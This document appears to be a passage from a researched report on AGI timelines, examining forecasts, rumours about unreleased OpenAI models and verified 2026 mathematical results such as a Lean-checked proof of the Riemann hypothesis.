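Few employers would accept a 50 percent success rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Then the length of task it completes with probability p is

T(p) = T(50%) × ln p ÷ ln 0.5.

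A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about five hours and a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. The measured figures look slightly worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the 80 percent horizon reached three hours in April 2026, when the best 50 percent horizons were 12 hours or more.

AI agents also still often need human help with long tasks. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that OpenAI's staff had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed. The success rate would be much lower if OpenAI counted only tasks done without help.

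The China-race argument depends more on research speed than on any test score, because the winner's lead is supposed to grow once AI does the research. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research speed, although its models write most of its code. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, as saying in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The company itself gave a lower figure for May, just over 80 percent of the code it merged into its products and systems.

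A simple formula shows how AI can write nearly all the code without research going much faster. If coding takes up a share f of researchers' time and AI makes it s times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If coding took half their time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would only double in speed. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how close AI is to taking over research.

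The wider economy has changed even less. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Observer describes the year's consumer products as disappointing. For example, OpenAI's checkout service did poorly in a trial with Walmart, though Walmart had more success with an assistant inside its own app.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

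At a briefing for Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to Astra itself. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, however, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", while saying that it was "sort of" here.

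Brockman had drawn attention to ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures how quickly a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. Marcus also rejected the claim.

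Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the problem was the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Johnson replied that what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. The company has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools. She concluded that nobody has a stable enough definition to judge whether Astra qualifies. If she is right, neither Brockman's claim nor a confident denial of it is justified.

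The charter's definition is vague, but Astra's public record still falls short of it. It is hard to call agents "autonomous" when they need help on many tasks lasting half a day, and nobody has shown that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Walsh's objection matters less for the China-race argument, because a system that fails at something a child finds easy might still be able to run a research laboratory.

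Proponents of racing also have a reason to want Brockman to be wrong, because if Astra is AGI, then AGI arrived without giving its developer or the developer's country dominance.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Critics of the AGI-is-near view have often cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and received 475 responses to a survey of its wider community. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, took this as good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. He also reported that 77 percent would prioritise designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over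 pursuing AGI directly.

The 76 percent were answering a question about methods, not dates. A person can believe that AGI needs new ideas and also expect those ideas soon. The investor Paul Graham said that AI insiders he had talked to held both views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. In the survey, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, for a total of 68 people. Yet 54 people said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have been in both groups. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that someone who thinks current methods are insufficient doesn't necessarily think AGI is far off.

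AAAI's panel also gave reasons for doubt. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked humanlike memory for events. Time horizons have grown a great deal since then, which weakens the first reason, but the other two are still common reasons for expecting AGI later.

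Forecasts that give a date and a definition are more useful for testing the premise. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its fourth round. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a public website. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and updates its dates every few months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, presents the project's latest figures alongside FRI's definition. Scott Alexander gives his own forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

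| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | April 2026 | AI can do an AI laboratory's coding in place of its staff | 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test, two exams and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
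| Scott Alexander | By June 2026 | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
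| AI Impacts, different question | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Kokotajlo's date is for AI that can replace programmers at an AI company, so his 2028 and the FRI experts' 2050 could both be right. The first Metaculus question sets a much lower bar than the second, which also requires a robot. AI Impacts asked when machines could outperform people, assuming that science continues undisrupted, so its figure excludes most of what governments do about AI.

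Forecasts can depend on a question's wording even when the definitions should lead to the same answer. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation as well. But AI Impacts' respondents put the second event 56 years after the first, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round of 2,778 respondents, gives a wider gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since a change of wording can move their answers by half a century, the respondents probably don't have a firm date in mind.

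The change between survey rounds is more informative, because the question about tasks stayed the same. The median forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then dropped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Only about a tenth of the people it contacted replied, and it thinks frontier lab staff are underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

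FRI's 2050 date for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. If it happens, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50 percent, so on those figures the overall chance is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

Forecasters who accept the same definition still disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. Alexander calls this question one of the biggest gaps in his own model. More AI researchers might produce runaway progress, or they might run short of compute and achieve little. He also thinks AI's current weaknesses might be hiding another, such as an inability to learn on the job. Because of these uncertainties, he gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and the same chance that it comes after 2045.

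### How well the forecasters have done

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Most underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters and the public did worst. As a member of FRI's panel, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026 with an unreleased model, but mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof.

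Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later Zvi estimated the true figure at about 40 percent. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promise in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* was also too early, but by less than many people expected. In February 2026 its forecasters judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and Observer reports that they moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. According to Todd, they later estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

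These results are evidence against the latest forecast dates for AGI, and FRI says that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the forecasters underestimated test scores and revenue but were about right to expect little change in employment and GDP. A person who expects AGI in 2050 may think that scores will keep rising while the tasks that tests leave out remain difficult, and Todd's comparison doesn't refute that view. The comparison also covers only eighteen months, all within the period of faster progress that Epoch AI says began in 2024.

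For the China-race argument, the chance of AGI within the next few years matters more than the median date. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that strategy depends little on whether the median is six or 15 years away, but a great deal on whether the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years is 20 percent or 50 percent. A proponent can use the published forecasts to defend a substantial chance of AGI by 2030, depending on the definition, and Krishnan had no basis for calling it disproven. But few of these forecasts support treating AGI by 2030 as settled.

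Some of the boldest forecasts of AGI will soon reach their predicted dates. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, ended its predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to judge the prediction right or wrong. Anthropic has been more specific. Amodei describes a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and Clark said it would be possible to build by the end of 2026. But if Anthropic builds such a system and keeps it inside the company, public benchmarks won't show whether Clark was right.

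## Rumours and staff claims about unreleased models, 2022 to 2025

In August 2025, a few weeks after GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, Delaney and Acharya pointed out in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that OpenAI had another model, good enough at mathematics to win gold in the leading school competition, that it would not release for months. They argued that laboratories increasingly hold systems "considerably ahead of what the public can access". Bolder claims had circulated for two years, including that OpenAI already had AGI. Enough time has passed to check the best-known of them against what appeared later.

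### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. ChatGPT ran on an older model when it amazed the public in November 2022, though OpenAI had already had the much stronger GPT-4 for about three months. Laboratories also use the months before a release to test and refine a model, so the delay isn't due to secrecy alone.

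The first famous rumour of secret AGI came in mid-September 2023, when an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that Sam Altman then repeated the sentence on Reddit, but edited his comment to say that he had only picked up a meme and that AGI "will not be announced with a Reddit comment". In early November he said that AGI still needed "another breakthrough".

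Two weeks later the board dismissed him, and he returned after four days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) connected the dismissal with a project called Q*. Two anonymous sources said researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity, and one of them said some people at OpenAI saw Q* as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. Q* solved mathematics problems only at the level of grade-school pupils, but the researchers were excited about what might follow. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do, and a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

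Altman came close to confirming the project when he called the report an "unfortunate leak", as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q\* project* noted. The Decoder also suggested that Jimmy Apples might have meant Q\*, citing Altman's 16 November remark that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". The dates fit badly, since Altman said this had happened "in the last couple weeks" and the Jimmy Apples post was two months old.

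By July 2024 OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. Axios also described a leaked scale on which OpenAI ranked AI from level one (chatbots) to level five (systems that can do the work of a whole organisation). OpenAI's leaders had just told staff that the company's systems were at level one and "on the cusp" of level two (human-level problem-solving). This contradicts the claim that OpenAI had built AGI by September 2023, unless its leaders were still hiding it from staff ten months later.

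The product appeared in September 2024 as o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. The public at first got only an early version, o1-preview, which scored about 45 percent. Even so, people outside the company could see the advance. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it was surprisingly difficult to write puzzles o1 couldn't solve, though a few did stump it. o1 also set a record on a test of science questions, outscoring experts with PhDs, but OpenAI warned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

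Shlegeris counts the ten months from the Q* reports to o1 as time that OpenAI kept o1 secret. That probably exaggerates how long a finished model sat unused, because the period runs from the first news of a method to the launch of a product. OpenAI must have spent much of that time getting the method to work.

### Claims that OpenAI already had AGI

In December 2024, a few days after the full release of o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI". He meant AI that is "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, calls this definition convenient and unconventional, but it is close to a common one. Her better objection is that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any serious and general way. Kazemi was also talking about a model that anyone could use, so his job gave him little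 relevant knowledge his critics lacked.

The rumours of January 2025 did concern capabilities that OpenAI had not disclosed. The company had shown its next model, o3, in December, and its staff kept hinting at more. Altman posted a six-word story: "Near the singularity; unclear which side." The writer Gwern Branwen speculated that OpenAI might have reached the point where its models improve themselves, and that "o4 or o5" would be able to automate AI research. Axios then reported that an unnamed company was about to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", and that OpenAI staff had told friends they were excited and frightened.

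On 20 January, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he said, as quoted in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had already written that many research problems remained unsolved. These denials deserve some weight, because hype helps a company that is raising money. But Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, points out that Altman had helped to create this hype.

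Days later OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and it released o3 in April. Neither could replace a research staff. Branwen's forecast also looks premature, because OpenAI's employees still often had to help its agents with half-day tasks in September 2026.

OpenAI's specific claim about o3 held up better, though not completely. In December it said that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, on which earlier models scored below 2 percent. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the unpublished problems and solutions, and its contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until the day of the announcement. Epoch AI kept some problems back for independent checks and had only a verbal promise that OpenAI wouldn't train on the rest. When Epoch AI tested o3 in April, it measured about 10 percent, according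 to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* That was still a large advance on earlier models. The two tests may have used different problems and amounts of compute, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

### The Olympiad model

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six new problems, which they must solve with complete proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without tools or the internet. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement. Three former medallists had graded each proof independently and agreed on a total of 35 points out of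 42, enough for gold. OpenAI published the proofs.

Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the same competition. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google had entered officially and the IMO certified its result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model.

Wei and Altman both said that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI wouldn't release anything this good at mathematics for months. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog concluded that, even before its release, GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. The inference was sound for mathematics, but it didn't show that OpenAI's lead was long-standing or large. Brown said that the result surprised even many OpenAI researchers, and Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had started the project only a few months earlier.

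Outsiders soon obtained similar results from public models. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write and improve a proof, then prompted the same model to list every error and gap. The model revised the proof, and the cycle repeated until the proof passed five checks. This way, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. The same models had scored between 21 and 38 percent in an independent test that let each pick the best of 32 attempts. Much of the gain may have come from longer reasoning, since one query to Gemini didn't allow enough for a typical IMO problem.

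Huang and Yang wrote their instructions specifically for proofs, whereas OpenAI said its methods were general and that it had done very little IMO-specific work. So they didn't reproduce OpenAI's achievement, but they showed that public models were closer to it than their ordinary scores suggested. An independent group, MathArena, confirmed the effect on a university-level contest, where the procedure raised Gemini's score from 58 to 95 percent.

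In November DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that anyone can download, and claimed a gold-medal score on the same IMO problems (quoted in Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). By then OpenAI was promising a "much better version" of its own model in the coming months. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* reports that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek told Gary Marcus this version would fix "just some" of the limitations of current language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which may or may not use the same techniques, later solved 15 of 48 problems when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that no earlier model had solved four of those 15.

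### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Source | What appeared | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a much stronger model than the public did (2022) | Shlegeris, looking back | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 7 months after pretraining | True |
| "AGI has been achieved internally" (September 2023) | Anonymous account | No AGI; o1, if the post referred to Q* | 12 months to o1 | False as stated |
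| Q* could be a breakthrough towards AGI (November 2023) | Anonymous sources, through Reuters | o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 months | Real advance in reasoning, well short of AGI |
| o1 is AGI (December 2024) | Kazemi, a named employee | o1 was already public | None | Unsupported; nothing hidden |
| o3 solves over 25 percent of FrontierMath (December 2024) | OpenAI | o3, April 2025, at about 10 percent | 4 months | Real advance, smaller than claimed |
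| OpenAI has AGI or self-improving models (January 2025) | Online speculation and staff hints | Operator in January, o3 in April | Up to 3 months | False; Altman denied having AGI |
| A model reached gold-medal level at the IMO (July 2025) | Named employees, with proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2, with a similar claimed score | 4 months until an open model claimed to match it | Well supported |

None of the claims about AGI held up, but the claims about a specific ability were at least partly right. This distinction is more useful than saying that the laboratories usually have something that is months ahead but less of an advance than rumoured. That description fits Q* well. It also fits the o3 claim and the rumours of January 2025, although OpenAI had already announced o3 by then. It doesn't fit GPT-4, which was better than Shlegeris thinks people would have expected, or the Olympiad model, which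 did roughly what OpenAI said.

A lead of several months would mean that AI is only moderately further along than public models suggest. At the ECI's growth rate since 2024, a hidden model ten months ahead would score about 12 points higher than the best public one. That is more than the gap between o1 and GPT-5. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 based on public models might reasonably move that forecast some months earlier, but this record gives no reason to think that AGI already exists.

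The table probably makes rumours look more reliable than they are. People remember Q* because o1 came afterwards, but they usually forget rumours that lead to nothing. The table could look the same even if people had started sixty rumours of secret breakthroughs in these years and nearly all of them were baseless. The owner of an anonymous account can also improve its record by deleting failures. One sceptic complained in 2023 that Jimmy Apples deleted old posts every few months, and that one of the account's supposed successes was a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022, almost three years before its release.

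Almost any release can also seem to confirm a vague rumour. OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, the full o1 in December, Operator in January 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Anyone who said during that period that something big was coming had to wait at most four months for the next release.

Selection can also hide real advances, because the table wouldn't include anything important that a laboratory built but nobody leaked or released. The record therefore can't rule out a larger secret, though a secret would get harder to keep as more staff used the model.

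### How much insiders know

Shlegeris tried to estimate the value of inside knowledge at AI companies. He asked how far in advance he would have to see public news and industry gossip for it to help his safety work as much as a job at a frontier company would. He guessed two and a half months, close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

Shlegeris often talks to people at the laboratories, so an ordinary reader is further behind than he is. His number also isn't an estimate of how far internal models lead public ones. He thinks insiders' most valuable knowledge is how companies train models to behave safely. He ranks early knowledge of capabilities second, and thinks it has become less of an advantage because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Staff know little about rival companies and sometimes misjudge their own products, as when ChatGPT's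 reception surprised the people who had built it.

Delaney and Acharya expected the gap to widen, because once a model can do much of the work of AI research, its owner has a strong reason to keep it away from competitors. In 2025 their main example of a wide gap was the Olympiad model, which others approached within months, but their argument is mostly about future models. Shlegeris partly agrees. He thinks that if one company pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it would feel less pressure to release its models, and outsiders would learn less at a time when they needed more information.

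The China-race argument usually treats a hidden American lead as an advantage, but AI Frontiers presents it as a weakness too, because China could steal the unreleased models. That could bring China level, whereas it would still be months behind if it stole a model after release. Google described the security of Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of RAND's five levels, the fifth of which is meant to keep out the world's most capable attackers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya admit that the strictest security could slow development, so protecting a secret lead could conflict with building quickly.

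They also want companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models. California's SB 53 already requires a limited version of this, in which companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

### How much a new claim should count

An outsider can judge a claim about an unreleased model with the same likelihood ratio that applies to a self-interested speaker. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a laboratory has secretly built AGI, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then an anonymous leak appears, of a kind that is three times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 3 to 19, and the probability is

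3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14 percent.

If the laboratory instead publishes a checkable result that is fifty times likelier if the claim is true, the odds become 50 to 19, and the probability is

50 ÷ (50 + 19) ≈ 72 percent.

The leak is weak evidence that a lab is near AGI because staff also get excited and talk about ordinary advances. The Q* leak was good evidence that OpenAI had a promising reasoning project, but poor evidence that it was near AGI. Further reports add no evidence if they all come from the same source. A reader who counted one leak three times would multiply the odds by 27 instead of 3 and arrive at 59 percent.

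A checkable result should get a ratio as high as fifty only if a system short of AGI would be very unlikely to produce it. The Olympiad proofs didn't meet that condition, because public models could soon solve the same problems with the right procedure.

From weakest to strongest, the evidence in these cases ranks roughly as follows:

1. An anonymous post without details, such as the one from Jimmy Apples. The writer loses nothing by being wrong.
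2. A news report based on anonymous sources, such as the Reuters report on Q*. The reporters know who the sources are but may be unable to test what they say.
3. A statement by a named employee, such as Kazemi's. He has a reputation to lose, but he may also be biased in favour of his employer, and much depends on what he means by AGI.
4. A company's own test score, such as OpenAI's figure for o3. It is specific enough for others to check once they have the model.
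5. Published output, such as OpenAI's Olympiad proofs. Any competent mathematician can check whether they are correct.
6. Output that outsiders have verified under known conditions, such as Google's certified Olympiad result or Epoch AI's tests of released models.

To judge a model's capability from its correct output, outsiders also need to know how many attempts it made and what help it had. OpenAI reported that a model based on o1 scored 213 points in the 2024 programming Olympiad with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, which put it in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

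## What outsiders can verify about the unreleased models of 2026

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos inside the company on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. However, Anthropic had announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview, and a limited number of outside organisations could use it through Project Glasswing. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested it in March.

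METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is good evidence that Mythos was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model with a horizon of about 12 hours, but it doesn't show how far ahead. If horizons double every four months, they grow from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months. The real gap may have been much larger, because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The boldest later claims concerned mathematics, where an outsider can check a result without any access to the model.

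### OpenAI's claims in September and October

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer, having named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The same day two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, released related papers showing that a smooth outside force can make the solutions of some fluid equations break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the quarrel that followed. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had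 pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The quarrel is about conduct and credit, and has little bearing on whether OpenAI's result is correct.

News reports disagree about what OpenAI claims to have solved. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, call the result a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* calls it part of a solution. In late November, about two months after OpenAI announced the result, Eisenstadt and Metz wrote only that AI "may" have solved the problem, so it was still unconfirmed. ENTER.CO also mentions a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. If those figures are right, the result is better evidence of what OpenAI can do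 with a very large budget than of what one copy of its model can do.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming the solutions could still take some time.

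Anyone with a suitable computer can check the manuscripts in Lean, but the rest need specialists willing to read them. Even if every manuscript is correct, outsiders can't calculate the model's success rate without knowing which problems it attempted and failed to solve.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, is the most famous open question in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

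ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

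Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier field. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

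He has not published a human-readable proof. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead. Formal proofs are often much longer than written ones, and Computational Complexity (2026) explains that mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Here the code has only about 68 lines per page of the draft, which suggests that the argument itself is extremely long.

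A small program called the kernel checks Lean proofs by testing whether each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel works by strict logic and has nothing in common with the statistical methods of a language model, so this isn't a case of one AI vouching for another. But a file can pass the kernel and still mislead people. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community (2025), one member recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately found ways to cheat it. The people who checked Alpöge's code had to rule out several such problems:

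- **The code might prove an easier theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis.** Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly.
- **The code might assume something that nobody has proved.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
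- **The kernel might have a bug.** The checkers also ran independent programs, including one called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect argument.
- **The code might interfere with the program checking it.** According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which can't run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

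On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. Some extra checks were still running the next day, including a recheck of the whole export by Lean's official kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately.

Individual mathematicians broadly agree with the certificate. Sutherland verified the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was right. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation for his colleagues. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions,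 but not for every broader class.

The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about the proof.

The theorem is much better documented than the model. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify which Claude model Alpöge had used. Axios later reported that it was an unreleased research version. Claude's share of the work is also uncertain because the only account comes from Alpöge, a prize-winning number theorist who steered the project. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked but had produced a new result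 about the zeta function in the attempt. The success three months later could reflect a better model, better guidance or both.

### Why this isn't proof of AGI

Few people expected the proof so soon. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and that in October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested humans and AI might solve it by 2050. The result also weakens the argument that AI's high test scores should be discounted because the tests consist of short problems, since the proof took six weeks of work on a quarter of a million pages.

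Mathematics has an advantage over most other work because Lean can check within minutes or hours whether an argument holds. A system can therefore try many ideas and discard the failures, and developers can use the results to train the model.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that the system behind it is an AGI. An AGI might well be able to prove it, but so might a system that is superb at mathematics, works with an expert and would fail at most office jobs.

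The China-race argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and a mathematical breakthrough is only indirect evidence that it can. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a similar burst of discoveries could come in deep learning as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and even a brilliant model would have to wait for the results.

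### What OpenAI's pretraining figures reveal

Pachocki made that prediction on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that includes measurements laboratories usually keep secret. The measurements are of base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't yet had the training that turns them into products.

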